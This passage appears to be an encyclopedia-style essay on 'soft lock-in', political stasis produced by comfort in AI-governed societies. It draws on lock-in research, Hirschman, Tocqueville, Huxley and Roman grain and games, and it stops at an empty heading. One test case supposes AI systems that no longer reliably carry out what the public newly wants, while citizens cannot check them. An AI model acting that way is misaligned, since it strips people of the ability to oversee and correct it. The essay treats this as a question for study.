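# Soft lock-in: lasting political stasis through comfort rather than coercion in AI-governed societies

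## What is soft lock-in, and how does it differ from rule by force?

Soft lock-in is a hypothetical condition in which a society's institutions stop changing because its members are comfortable, without anyone having to threaten them. In the version that worries some AI researchers, capable AI systems provide for people so well that few want to object, leave or reform anything, and over time the society loses the means to change course. Alexis de Tocqueville and Aldous Huxley both imagined societies of roughly this kind before computers existed.

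Soft lock-in is part of a wider debate about whether advanced AI could make political arrangements permanent. Much of that debate concerns force. A ruling group with AI soldiers, AI police and complete surveillance would no longer depend on human soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Soft lock-in would produce the same stasis through comfort, and it could happen in a country with a parliament, free elections and police who have little to do. The society must be AI-governed, meaning that AI systems do most of the administering, allocating and advising, whoever formally rules. Provision means the goods, services, care, advice and entertainment that people receive from or through those systems.

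### Lock-in and path dependence

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in by what happens to uncertainty. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which takes its name from artificial general intelligence, AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, they call a feature of the long-term future locked in at a given time if two things hold:

- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
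- After that time, the uncertainty is much smaller, and far fewer possibilities keep a non-trivial probability.

The uncertainty here is that of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and treats only things like the weather, or the genes of people not yet born, as random. A society can therefore be locked in without anyone inside it noticing. Human extinction is the obvious example of lock-in. Another is a future in which separate groups of settlers head into space in different directions, after which nobody can coordinate the whole of humanity again. This can happen without a tyrant or anyone intending it.

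The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this wording because it requires saying for whom change is impossible, which is awkward when a society includes beings designed to dislike certain changes. They admit that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision to make one individual's current vision of society permanent from the settled view of a thoughtful people who have reflected a great deal and remain open to changing their minds, but are unlikely to do so. This is a serious gap for soft lock-in, since either could produce a contented society.

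William MacAskill, another philosopher, adopts the definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and concludes from it that lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path dependence. Path dependence is the process by which early events constrain later ones, as when a country that laid its first railways to one gauge keeps building to that gauge. Many writers distinguish the two terms more sharply. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) reserves "lock-in" for the processes that make a particular choice hard to reverse, such as sunk costs and organisational routine. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, treats lock-in as a stricter form of path dependence in which a past choice rules out the alternatives.

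MacAskill objects that the stricter reading implies that change is impossible, and so leaves out some of the cases he cares about most. Powerful people might shape a society in a certain way and keep doing so indefinitely, even though they could change their views tomorrow and alter everything. MacAskill wants to count that as lock-in, and he accepts that this leaves no sharp boundary between lock-in and weaker sorts of path dependence. A locked-in society could also keep changing within a narrow range, such as by swinging between boom and bust forever.

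*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines lock-in more narrowly, as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, and models a group of people and AI systems who learn from one another. The critical point is where (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1, with N the number of agents and λ₁ and λ₂ the trust between humans and AI in each direction. When the product was 0.9, the group's belief converged on the truth; when it was 1.1, the belief settled on a falsehood in all 15 simulations. In a group of 101, trust of only 0.1 each way is enough to reach the critical point. In this model, beliefs become entrenched without coercion or comfort playing any part.

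Lock-in, in the broad sense that is useful for studying comfort and politics, is an event after which the range of likely long-run outcomes for some feature of society is much smaller than before. The feature may be as modest as how one country makes its laws. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are concerned with the values of every powerful actor on Earth over millions of years, but the basic definition doesn't require that scale.

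### Dystopias that people want

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, counts lock-in among the ways humanity could lose its long-term potential. One of these ways is an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Ord divides these dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. A summary on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists three types: undesired dystopias, which nobody wants; enforced dystopias, which some people want and impose on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*; and desired dystopias, which most people want.

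Soft lock-in is closest to the desired dystopia, though the fit is loose. In the EA Forum's example of a desired dystopia, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, people hand over more and more to digital minds until the world is full of intricate, thriving activity but contains no consciousness. Its inhabitants might insist that their lives were worth living, but nothing would be good or bad for any of them. A softly locked-in society, by contrast, contains real people who are enjoying themselves.

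The word "dystopia" also implies from the start that the future it describes is bad. Ord's category compares a future with what humanity could have achieved, so it can include a pleasant world. According to the EA Forum entry, classical utilitarianism might count even a world where everyone lived for ever as the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries do, because most of the attainable value would never come about. Someone who prioritises preventing suffering could find very little wrong with the same world.

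### Exit, voice and the means to use them

The economist Albert Hirschman's terms "exit" and "voice" help describe what comfortable people have stopped doing. According to his *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), people who are dissatisfied with a group can either leave, which is exit, or try to change it from within, which is voice. Voice includes complaints, votes, protests and organising. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short guide to the book, notes that voice is often more difficult and stressful than exit. The person who speaks up bears the burden, any benefit goes to everyone, and one complaint on its own seldom achieves much.

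Hirschman had experienced rule by force himself. In an essay on refugees, Heins (2020) quotes his recollection of the Jewish community in Germany after Hitler took power. Most of the young emigrated, Hirschman among them, and left a badly weakened community behind. Effective voice was no longer practically possible, whether people left or stayed. Hirschman suspected that repressed guilt about this was the true origin of the book.

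According to the Tufts University guide, it is a sign of oppression when people can neither leave nor speak. Soft lock-in would begin without that sign. The border would be open and the complaints office would answer within seconds, but hardly anyone would use either. An observer would see only acquiescence, meaning an absence of open opposition, and could not easily tell from a distance whether people were content, frightened, resigned or badly informed.

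Demand for change is how many people want institutions changed, and how strongly. Capacity for change is the skills, organisations, legal routes and alternatives people could use if they wanted change. A country can have plenty of one without the other. People with a free press, strong unions and no grievances have capacity but little demand, while prison inmates have a great deal of demand but little capacity.

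Demand for change can fall even among people who think no better of the present arrangements than they did before, because good provision gives them more to lose by leaving. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) makes this argument about science. If researchers use AI mainly to work faster inside existing theories, those theories become more productive, so scientists lose more by abandoning them and have less incentive to look for others. This forecast is about science, and citizens differ from scientists in many ways, but the same logic applies to any system that gets better at what it already does.

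Capacity can fall for a different reason, which *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) puts into a formula. The benefit to a person of delegating a task to AI is

U = P/C + rn

where P is the rate at which delegation succeeds, C is the effort it costs, n is how many people delegate, and r is the advantage of doing what others do. The twist is that P falls as n rises. Errors spread without anyone catching them, and people who no longer do the work lose the ability to judge the results. Some invented numbers show why this need not stop anybody. Say that doing a task yourself costs 10 units of effort and succeeds 95 per cent of the time, while delegating costs 1 unit and, now that everyone does it, succeeds only 70 per cent of the time. Success per unit of effort is 0.095 for doing it yourself and 0.7 for delegating. Each person still does well to delegate, although the results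 have become worse and fewer people can tell. The formula is a piece of theory, of course, and how fast such skills decay in practice is a matter for measurement.

### A working definition

Soft lock-in has no settled definition. The one used from here on is a working definition, put together for the purpose, and a society must meet all four of its conditions:

1. Provision lowers the demand for dissent, exit or reform.
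2. Threats and punishments do not do the main work of keeping people quiet.
3. Capacity for change falls as well.
4. The state of affairs would probably persist even if people came to want something else.

The persistence requirement does the most to separate soft lock-in from ordinary contentment. It is also the hardest to check, because it concerns what would happen if people wanted something they do not want now. It is compatible with MacAskill's point that a state can be locked in even if those with power could change it, because "people" here means the population at large. A ruler, a company or whoever directs the AI systems might still be able to change everything, but the rest of the population would no longer be able to bring about a change they wanted.

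This makes the definition stricter than Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's. They would count a constitution as locked in if an observer could be sure that a happy people would never wish to change it, even if it were easy to amend. Under the working definition, that would not be soft lock-in. Soft lock-in is also narrower than gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, because that loss could make people poor and furious.

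The four conditions don't imply that the result is bad. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it might be good to make some things, such as basic human rights, predictably true for a very long time, and that some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from taking hold. The definition leaves open the ethical question of whether contentment can make up for a lost ability to choose, because building in an answer would hide the argument.

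### Test cases

In a prosperous democracy where AI systems run the hospitals, the tax office and the schools, turnout might be low and mass protest a distant memory. But suppose a fixed number of signatures still forces a referendum, and officials still carry out the result when it goes against them. This society is quiet but not locked in, because its citizens could change its institutions if they changed their minds. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe something similar with approval, an institution that is stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting. It is hard to know whether the referendum still works, however, because a procedure that nobody has used for fifty years may have stopped working even though the law is unchanged.

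A surveillance state is easier to classify as rule by force. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could easily watch everyone else as closely as it needed to. It could stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from leaving to settle empty parts of space. In Hirschman's terms, it would forcibly close off exit and the most dangerous sorts of voice. Such a regime might last for millions of years and keep its subjects well fed, but it isn't soft lock-in, because its stability depends on stopping or punishing those who resist.

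MacAskill raises a possibility that falls between the surveillance state and soft lock-in. He thinks the subjects of a dictatorship built after the arrival of AGI would probably endorse it, because somebody would have designed them to, and a ruler who knows that the citizens will never rebel has no need to watch them. Such a regime doesn't threaten its subjects, but it doesn't win them over by providing for them either, since they were made to support it. The working definition of soft lock-in excludes them because it covers people who could have wanted something else and stopped wanting it because they were served well.

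A population can also dislike its system but be unable to coordinate against it. The EA Forum entry gives an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which a society has two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate this, but each complies out of fear that the others will enforce the rules, even though no ruler is giving orders. The same entry mentions a milder case without threats, in which people use up a common resource they would all prefer to conserve, because one person's restraint achieves nothing. That society is free of coercion, but it still isn't a case of soft lock-in, because demand for change is high and people are held back by their inability to act together rather than by comfort.

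Soft lock-in is clearest in a well-supplied society that no longer knows how to run its own institutions. Suppose that for three generations AI systems have drafted the laws, set budgets, assigned housing and decided appeals, all better than the officials they replaced. Elections continue, but parties and unions have dwindled because people have nothing to complain about. Then most people decide they want the housing rules changed. Nobody outside the AI systems can write new rules, work out what they would cost, or check whether the reform is in place when the systems report that it is.

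If the people could ask the AI systems to make the change, and the systems faithfully did so, the loss of skill would matter no more than the average driver's inability to build a car. The society would then be like the democracy with working referendums, but with less effort from its citizens. It is a clear case of soft lock-in only if the systems, or whoever directs them, do not reliably carry out what the public newly wants, and the public has no independent way to discover or correct this. People who expect AI systems to keep carrying out the public's wishes therefore have much less reason to fear soft lock-in, although they should probably explain how anyone could check that the systems are doing so.

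### When comfort can be taken away

Real societies mix comfort with coercion, and the benefits that make people comfortable can also be used to threaten them. Suppose one system provides a person's home, income and medical care. If the person receives these regardless of what they say in public, the benefits can prevent dissent only by reducing the wish to object. Now add a rule that persistent critics drop to the bottom of the housing list. Nobody goes to prison, but the rule threatens people who have nowhere else to live. The threat grows as the benefits improve, because people have more to lose.

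People who believe that critics do badly may keep quiet even if no rule penalizes criticism, and officials can then truthfully deny that they have punished anyone. Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* predicts that AI will blur the line between "creature comforts and dystopian dependency", and between public order and oppressive surveillance. It adds that what counts as dependency is partly subjective. That is fair for many things people enjoy, such as video games. It is less persuasive for a home or a course of medical treatment, where one can ask fairly concretely what a person would lose by complaining and whether they could get it elsewhere.

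Softness therefore comes in degrees, and the definition allows for some threats as long as comfort is the main reason the society stays as it is. Two thought experiments help place a society on the scale. In one, the penalties for dissent vanish overnight while the provision continues. If people then start to dissent, fear was keeping them quiet. In the other, the provision becomes unconditional and people can get it from several independent suppliers. If criticism then increases, the earlier silence was partly due to dependence, however satisfied everyone said they were. A society can also move along the scale without any visible event. One contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Resilience in the AI era takes two forms* warns that people who are good at adapting, but have little power to refuse or to change direction, may form a society that looks stable while it drifts into systems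 of control. The comforts could stay the same throughout while the terms on which people receive them change.

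## Who has argued that comfort can do the work of force?

The idea that comfort can keep people obedient is at least as old as the Roman Empire. The writers who did most to develop it are the Roman historian Tacitus, the sixteenth-century French judge Étienne de La Boétie, Tocqueville, Huxley and the German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse. People often quote them together, but they agree less than that suggests. Comfort might change people's motives, so that they stop wanting freedom. It might change their habits, so that they no longer know how to use it. Or it might empty the institutions, such as town councils and unions, through which they could act. Some of these losses are much easier to reverse than others, since people can start wanting something again within a day but need years to rebuild a union.

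### Baths, taverns and games

In *Agricola*, Tacitus describes how his father-in-law, Gnaeus Julius Agricola, the Roman governor of Britain, spent the winter of AD 78–79, between two campaigns, trying to accustom a scattered and warlike people to peace "through the charms of luxury". Agricola gave encouragement and public money for temples, courts and houses, praised the energetic, scolded the idle, and gave the chiefs' sons a liberal education. The Britons competed for his praise instead of being compelled. Those who had spurned Latin now wanted to speak it well, and the toga became fashionable, followed by colonnades, baths and elegant dinners. Tacitus concludes that the Britons, in their ignorance, called this culture when it was part of their enslavement.

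Most Britons had none of the Roman luxuries Tacitus describes. In *Tacitus Agricola XXI*, a commentary on the passage, Marie Roux notes that only a few members of the elite wore the toga at that date. Tacitus's claim that luxury helped subdue the Britons therefore concerns the motives of the people best placed to lead a revolt. The army had also arrived before the luxuries. Roux cites the classicist Myles Lavan, who thinks Tacitus regarded the Britons' subjection as unavoidable and luxury as a sort of catalyst. The historian Greg Woolf calls Tacitus's treatment of Roman culture in the passage "original, rhetorical and unrepresentative". Tacitus would be wrong if leaders who took up Roman ways rebelled about as often as leaders who didn't. At least one leader who had taken up Roman ways did rebel, though one case doesn't settle the matter. Julius Civilis, a Roman citizen who had served in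 the Roman army for many years, led a revolt on the Rhine in AD 69 and 70.

La Boétie turned the idea into a general theory of tyranny in his discourse on voluntary servitude, written around 1552 or 1553 according to Liberty Fund's *Étienne de la Boétie, "The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude"*. One of his examples is the Persian king Cyrus, who faced a rebellion in Sardis, the capital of Lydia, after capturing it. Cyrus didn't want to sack a fine city or keep an army there, so he set up brothels, taverns and public games and told the inhabitants to enjoy them. He never had to use force against the Lydians again. La Boétie thought the Roman emperors had done much the same with feasts and gladiators, the "bread and circuses" of the poet Juvenal. He argued that the crowds who cheered for a coin and a bushel of wheat were getting back a fraction of what the emperor had taken from them.

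The Lydian story is weaker evidence than it looks. In the much older version by the Greek historian Herodotus, Cyrus also forbids the Lydians to own weapons, so nobody can tell whether the pleasures or the disarmament kept them quiet.

La Boétie argued that the first reason people serve willingly is custom, and he did not think pleasure was the main support of tyranny. Their ancestors submitted to force, but they were born into submission and have never known anything else. He retells a story about two dogs from one litter, one fattened in a kitchen and the other trained in the fields. When they were shown a bowl of soup and a hare, the kitchen dog ran to the soup and the field dog ran to the hare.

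La Boétie gave the greatest weight to patronage, which he considered the secret of domination. He wrote that five or six people profit directly from the tyrant, six hundred profit under them, six thousand under the six hundred, and so on until perhaps millions have something to lose. One way to test his account is to look at what happens when a ruler cancels public games but keeps paying his officials. The ruler should be in trouble if games matter most, but hardly affected if patronage does.

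### Why Tocqueville didn't trust elections

Tocqueville, in *Democracy In America*, whose second volume came out in 1840, describes a despotism that could arise without a conqueror or a scheming king. It would be "more extensive and more mild" than the tyrannies of the ancient world. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Equality breaks the old ties of rank and obligation. Each person lives apart, with children and a few friends, as a stranger to everyone else.
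2. People in this position turn to small private pleasures and spend their energy on getting them.
3. A protective central power grows up above them. It looks after their safety, supplies their needs, manages their main concerns and regulates how they pass on property. Its officials are glad for people to be happy, so long as the happiness comes from them alone.
4. With so much done for them, people have less and less occasion to decide anything. A mesh of small, uniform rules covers what is left, and they gradually lose the ability to act for themselves.

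In this account, citizens withdraw from politics to pursue private pleasure, without anyone tormenting them. The lasting damage is that they lose the habit of taking part.

Tocqueville thought elections were too rare to solve the problem. People deal with the administration over small matters every day, and they get used to giving way. A vote every few years interrupts this only long enough for them to choose their master. He thought freedom less necessary in great things than in little ones, if a people could be sure of having one without the other. He also expected people who had given up managing their own affairs to choose their rulers badly. He found it strange that governments judged citizens unfit for minor business that needed only good sense, and then gave them immense power over the state. He still thought an elected guardian "infinitely preferable" to an unaccountable one.

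His remedies are meant to give people practice in governing and allies. He wanted private citizens to serve temporarily on local public bodies and share in the work of administration, and elected officers to do what aristocrats had once done. He favored political, commercial and literary associations because a government can easily crush a lone citizen but not a large association. He also relied on a free press, which lets an isolated person appeal to the whole nation, and on courts, which must hear a complaint however weak the person who brings it.

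Tocqueville was thus describing a loss of the capacity for change more than a loss of demand for it. But he didn't expect the elected version to last. He called a constitution that was republican at the top and despotic everywhere else "a short-lived monster". He thought bad rulers and an inept people would soon ruin it, and the nation would either create freer institutions or submit to a single master. By his account, it would fail the persistence condition in the working definition of soft lock-in. AI might remove the weakness he expected to ruin it, since competent machines could keep services running however inept the voters became.

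Tocqueville's argument would be weakened by a country where the state does a great deal for people and they still organise and run local bodies as much as before. Sweden and Denmark look rather like this, with large welfare states, high turnout, strong unions and busy local government. He could reply that associations and local councils are the remedy he prescribed. That would support his remedy, but it would also mean that generous provision is much less dangerous on its own than his description of the protective power suggests.

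### Wants made to order

Huxley didn't think comfort alone could replace force. In his 1932 novel *Brave New World*, he imagines a World State that tried violence first. After a ruinous war, the authorities forced everyone to consume a certain amount each year. When people refused, the authorities machine-gunned eight hundred of them at Golders Green and gassed two thousand at the British Museum. Eventually the Controllers, who run the state, "realized that force was no good". They switched to growing embryos in bottles, conditioning infants and repeating slogans to sleeping children, 62,400 times over four years. A pleasant drug, soma, relieved any remaining unhappiness.

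Mustapha Mond, one of the Controllers in Huxley's *Brave New World*, explains why pleasure needs this support. When all of Ireland adopted a four-hour working day, the extra leisure led to unrest and a large rise in soma use. When the Controllers settled Cyprus with 22,000 members of the highest caste, whose conditioning let them make some choices for themselves, a civil war broke out within six years and killed 19,000 of them. The state also bans Shakespeare, restricts science and sends misfits to islands. Mond supposes that without the islands he would have to put the misfits in the lethal chamber. The novel isn't evidence about real people, but it shows that Huxley had little trust in comfort to keep the peace.

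In the 1946 foreword to *Brave New World*, Huxley wrote that people cannot come to love their servitude without economic security, but that they very quickly take security for granted. He concluded that rulers would also need better techniques of suggestion, a science for fitting people to their place in society, a safe substitute for alcohol and, in the long run, eugenics. This makes his World State a poor example of soft lock-in, because its citizens never had a chance to want anything else. They are much like the subjects of MacAskill's imagined dictatorship, who were designed to approve of it.

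Huxley compared his dystopia with Orwell's in an October 1949 letter to Orwell, which Letters of Note's *1984 v a brave new world* reproduces. He doubted that "the boot-on-the-face" could go on indefinitely, and expected rulers to discover within a generation that infant conditioning and hypnosis under drugs were more efficient than clubs and prisons. In *Brave New World Revisited* (1958), he drew on research into animal behaviour to argue that control through reward works better in the long run than control through punishment, because punishment stops an action for a while but doesn't permanently reduce the tendency to repeat it. It would count against this argument if rulers who give generous rewards still needed just as many police, or if reigns of terror outlasted milder regimes.

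Marcuse moved the argument from an imaginary dictatorship to post-war America. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) he argued that advanced industrial society creates many of the needs it satisfies. Advertising teaches people to want a new car or a certain way of relaxing, the economy supplies it, and people who get what they want see no reason to oppose the system that provides it. Unions and opposition parties stop seeking a different society and bargain for a larger share of this one. No ruler has to plan any of this. Marcuse called the needs created this way false because powerful interests impose them and because these needs perpetuate toil and injustice.

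It is hard to say what would prove Marcuse wrong. He held that people must in the end decide for themselves which of their needs are real, but that they can do so only once they are free enough to answer. A worker's report of being satisfied therefore can't refute him. (The same difficulty applies to the idea of an adaptive preference, one that has narrowed to fit the options a person has.) Behaviour is a fairer test. If Marcuse was right, manufactured needs should fade when the advertising stops, and prosperity should make radical opposition rarer. But four years after his book came out, students from comfortable families revolted across much of the rich world, and some of them quoted him.

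### Weak evidence and strong dislikes

None of these writers measured anything. They offer an anecdote about a conquered city, a traveller's reflections and a novel, along with very confident claims about what pleasure does to people. Tocqueville at least describes his mechanism clearly enough for others to test. Their agreement is weak evidence because they were not independent of one another, and La Boétie cites Tacitus on the Roman people's grief for Nero.

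Some of them also despised the pleasures they described, and a writer who does so can easily mistake people who are enjoying themselves for people who have given up. La Boétie called the crowds at the games fools, and Tocqueville wrote of "petty and paltry pleasures". Huxley sneered at cinema and commercial music, and he "absolutely detested mass culture", according to the journalist Christopher Hitchens in a foreword to *Brave New World*.

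Tocqueville's nostalgia raises a similar doubt. In *Tocqueville on Servants, Servitude, and Impersonal Domination* (2025), the political theorist Dimitrios Halikias finds Tocqueville's sympathy for medieval society exaggerated at times. Halikias thinks aristocratic prejudice may explain it, though Tocqueville may also have been deliberately sharpening a contrast. The equality that supposedly led to mild despotism existed only among free white men, while force kept about two million people enslaved in the America Tocqueville visited.

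These writers have poor or disputed records as forecasters. In 1958 Huxley thought it "a pretty safe bet" that all the world's overpopulated, underdeveloped countries would be under totalitarian rule within twenty years. But in 1977 Indian voters removed a government that had suspended their civil liberties. Huxley based his prediction on population growth, so its failure is weak evidence about comfort, but it is a reason to discount his confidence.

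The debate over Tocqueville's forecast is partly about the welfare state. Mises Wire's *Soft Despotism and Sacred Liberty*, a libertarian essay, treats a century of growing bureaucracy and waning civic virtue as proof of his foresight. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, in *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*, applies his warning to OpenAI's proposals for a larger safety net. But a growing bureaucracy confirms only half of his argument. The other half is that people lose the habit of self-government because of it, and the size of the state is no evidence of that. Tocqueville wanted a democratic people to have an "active and powerful" government, and thought the task was to stop it from abusing its strength. On Halikias's reading, the market and public opinion can discipline people as impersonally as the state does, so a country could halve its welfare budget and still have soft despotism.

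### Help fitted to each person

Tocqueville's protective power took hold of people one at a time but put them all under the same rules. In a prize essay for the Cosmos Institute, which promotes philosophy among technologists, AI researcher Chris Pang argues that such a power has always been limited in how precisely it can fit its guidance to a person and how efficiently it can deliver that guidance. Private tutors can adapt to each student, but they are scarce, and standard lessons reach everyone but suit few people well. AI could tailor guidance to each person and still reach everyone. Even Huxley's World State conditioned people in broad castes, Pang notes, which left room for a misfit like the character Bernard Marx.

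Tocqueville had no reason to consider rules fitted to each person, but they could matter to his argument. Uniform rules annoy many people in the same way, giving them a shared grievance to organise around. If an AI system settles each complaint separately and to the complainant's satisfaction, neighbours may never learn that they had the same one. But a system that makes exceptions could also leave more room for the original and energetic people whom Tocqueville expected uniform rules to hold back.

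Brendan McCord, founder of the Cosmos Institute, warns in his 2026 lecture *Greatness and the Machine* that AI could join two dangers that were separate in Tocqueville's time: a state that manages what people do, and a majority opinion that governs what they think. His example is an invented journalist, Elena, who starts by having an AI assistant summarise documents and gradually comes to rely on it by default. She turns in stories faster, her editor is delighted, and she has never felt more independent. But every rival on her beat consults the same assistant and gets the same consensus view.

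This is hard to reconcile with Pang's essay, in which every citizen could have a "customized cult leader". Both might be right if AI systems adapt how they speak to each user but tell everyone much the same things. But anyone looking for the effect in real data would need to know whether to expect people's opinions to converge or diverge.

McCord considers the objection that good teachers also shape what their pupils think. He answers that a teacher prepares pupils to set their own questions, whereas a tutelary power is content for people to need it forever. One practical test of the difference is whether, after a year of help, people can do more without it than they could before. McCord proposes that the builders of AI tools put some resistance back where it makes the user stronger.

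The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more hopeful about help fitted to each person. His paper "Liberal AI" proposes "Choice Engines" that would correct each person's biases and gaps in knowledge while leaving everyone free to choose otherwise. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* criticises the paper, arguing that the greatest danger of a Choice Engine is that it works. Tocqueville would have recognised the worry that, if the advice is nearly always better than their own judgment, people remain free to ignore it but get very little practice in using that freedom.

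A.E. Snow, the pseudonymous author of the institute's other prize essay, thinks AI could make citizens superfluous as well as keep them in childhood. Tocqueville's state couldn't let people become entirely helpless because it still needed them to work, vote, administer and fight. A state that used machines for these tasks might look efficient and even benevolent while people lost any real influence over it, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) also warns. Snow places hope in the voluntary associations that Tocqueville admired, since replacing the members of a chess club with machines would defeat its purpose. That is true, but Tocqueville valued associations partly because they had enough wealth and influence to defend their rights against the government. Citizens could have many chess clubs and still have no leverage over rulers who needed nothing from them.

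## Did free grain and public games keep Rome quiet?

Rome is the example people most often give of a population that comfort kept quiet. The phrase "bread and circuses" comes from Juvenal, a satirist of the early second century AD, but his poem doesn't make the argument that La Boétie and many later writers have used it to support.

Juvenal's *Satire X* mocks people who pray for things that will ruin them. One of his examples is Sejanus, who commanded the emperor's bodyguard, the Praetorian Guard, and was for a time the second most powerful man in the empire. He fell in AD 31 after a letter arrived from the emperor Tiberius, and the crowd celebrated his death while his statues were melted down into basins and frying pans. Juvenal remarks that the same crowd would have hailed Sejanus as emperor if Tiberius had died first. In his telling, the Roman people stopped caring how the state was run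 once they no longer had votes to sell. They had once granted high office and command of the legions, but now they cared only about bread and circuses.

In this account the people lose their votes first and their interest in public affairs afterwards. Devereaux (2024), in the history blog *Collections*, points out that Juvenal never says anyone bribed the Romans into giving up their power, or that food and races kept them under control. About thirty lines later Juvenal blames ambitious men, including one who "brought the Romans under his lash". The Romans he describes acquiesce out of fear rather than contentment. They agree to hurry to the riverbank and trample on Sejanus's corpse, and to make sure their slaves see them do it, so that no slave can accuse them of disloyalty.

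Marcus Cornelius Fronto, who taught the future emperor Marcus Aurelius, came much closer to the modern meaning of the phrase. In a mid-second-century passage reproduced in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Emperor and the Plebs*, he praises an emperor for attending even to actors and circus performers. He thought that grain and shows, above all, held the Roman people fast. In his view, neglecting serious business did more harm, but neglecting amusements made a ruler more unpopular. He added that gifts of money appeased only the people on the grain list, one by one, while shows pleased everybody. The passage is good evidence of what people close to the throne believed, but Fronto was an orator paying a compliment, and his advice assumes that the public would turn against an emperor who let the shows lapse.

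Some Romans claimed that free grain corrupted the plebs, the ordinary citizens. The claim appears in a letter to Caesar that may or may not be by the historian Sallust. Virlouvet (1995) quotes the letter in *Tessera Frumentaria*, a study of how the distributions worked, and warns that such judgements came from a quarrelsome elite who counted nearly everyone outside their own circles as poor.

### Five measures of grain a month

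Harvests varied so much in the ancient world that most large cities took steps to steady food prices. Devereaux notes that democratic Athens organised grain imports and restricted hoarding. Roman officials had regulated the grain trade for generations before the distributions began. In 123 BC Gaius Gracchus, an elected tribune, passed a law that let citizens in Rome buy a monthly ration at a low fixed price. Another tribune, Clodius, made the ration free in 58 BC.

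The list of grain recipients grew to 320,000. According to Suetonius's *The Life of Julius Caesar*, Caesar cut it to 150,000 and had officials replace those who died each year with people not on the list. Augustus settled on about 200,000. Recipients had to be citizens, and probably legally independent ones, so a household usually drew a single ration. Slaves and foreigners, who made up a good part of the city's population, were not eligible.

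The ration was five modii of wheat a month. A modius was nearly nine litres, and Virlouvet puts the weight of five at about 35 kilograms, less than two people ate in a month. Devereaux thinks a whole household needed 100 to 200 modii of grain a year, so the 60 it received covered between 30 and 60 per cent. The wheat came unmilled, and a family that took it to a mill-and-bakery gave up a percentage of it as payment. The family still had to find the rent and the rest of its food, and most recipients seem to have been working people for whom the grain was a supplement. The emperor Vespasian evidently thought the poor depended on wages, because when an engineer offered him a cheap way of moving columns up to the Capitol, he rewarded the man but refused to use the invention, saying "You must let me feed my poor commons."

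The grain distributions covered only part of the city. Devereaux estimates that they supplied about a fifth of its grain, but the true share may have been larger. If each of the 200,000 rations fed one to two people, they fed 200,000 to 400,000 in a city of nearly a million. Hardly anyone outside Rome received the grain, so it can't explain why the provinces obeyed. Fewer than one in two hundred of the empire's perhaps 50 or 60 million inhabitants were on the list, and many of the others grew wheat that Rome took from them. Devereaux estimates that under Augustus the distributions cost about 60 million sesterces a year, and the army well over 400 million.

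### Who went to the games, and who paid

The circuses were chariot races, the most popular of many public entertainments, which also included plays, athletics, animal hunts and gladiators. Most were part of religious festivals, and the Romans believed that the races were older than the Republic. Magistrates gave the games, often spending their own money to impress voters, and emperors later gave the grandest ones. Augustus's own record of his reign, in a translation from the Cambridge School Classics Project (2017), lists eight gladiatorial shows in his own name or those of his sons and grandsons, with about 10,000 fighters in all. He also gave games four times in his own name and twenty-three times for other magistrates. Eight gladiatorial shows in more than forty years would not have kept people too busy for politics, although the races were much more frequent.

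Elite writers tended to portray the audience as the idle poor. Tacitus contrasts the respectable part of the people with a "sordid" plebs devoted to the circus and the theatre. The French historian Paul Veyne, in a summary of his 1990–91 lectures on the Collège de France website (2023), replies that everyone went to the shows, including slaves and senators, but only the poor got a reputation for it. If the races made people lose interest in politics, they should have had the same effect on senators, but senators kept plotting for centuries.

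### Which came first, the comfort or the loss of power?

Romans had cheap grain for more than seventy years before Caesar became dictator. Those years were some of the most turbulent in Roman politics, although going by the dates alone, comfort could have weakened the Republic. Clodius, who made the grain free, also led street gangs. After a rival's followers killed him in 52 BC, a crowd cremated his body in the Senate house and burned the building down.

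Caesar took power by winning a civil war. According to Plutarch's biography, he then feasted the people on 20,000 dining couches and staged gladiator fights and a sea battle. But he struck more than half of the recipients off the grain list. Suetonius reports that he let the people freely choose only half the magistrates below the rank of consul, and sent each voting district a note recommending his own candidates for the other half. Augustus gradually moved nearly all the powers of the popular assemblies to the Senate or to himself. In AD 14 his successor Tiberius transferred the election of magistrates to the Senate, and Tacitus says the people only grumbled.

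Devereaux thinks the Romans gave up their votes in return for peace because they were exhausted by the civil wars fought on and off between 91 and 31 BC. He estimates, very roughly, that Italy supplied something under 170,000 soldiers a year to fight in them. By the end, almost nobody alive could remember the Republic working well.

That is more plausible than bribery, but it doesn't make the gifts irrelevant. Augustus's record, also available in English on Lexundria, mentions three payments of 400 sesterces a head, each to at least 250,000 people. By Devereaux's figures, a year of free grain cost about 300 sesterces per recipient, so each payment was worth more than a year's rations. Money may have helped keep the loyalty that peace had won. Exhaustion also explains less with each generation. A Roman born in AD 20 grew up with no civil war to recover from, but also with no experience of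 real elections.

The emperors kept soldiers close by as well. Under the Republic, generals normally had to leave their armies outside the city. Tacitus counts nine praetorian and three urban cohorts in the capital under Tiberius. Historians disagree about whether a cohort had 500 men or 1,000, so the total was between 6,000 and 12,000. That many soldiers could break up a crowd, but they could not have held down a million determined people.

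### Shouting at the emperor

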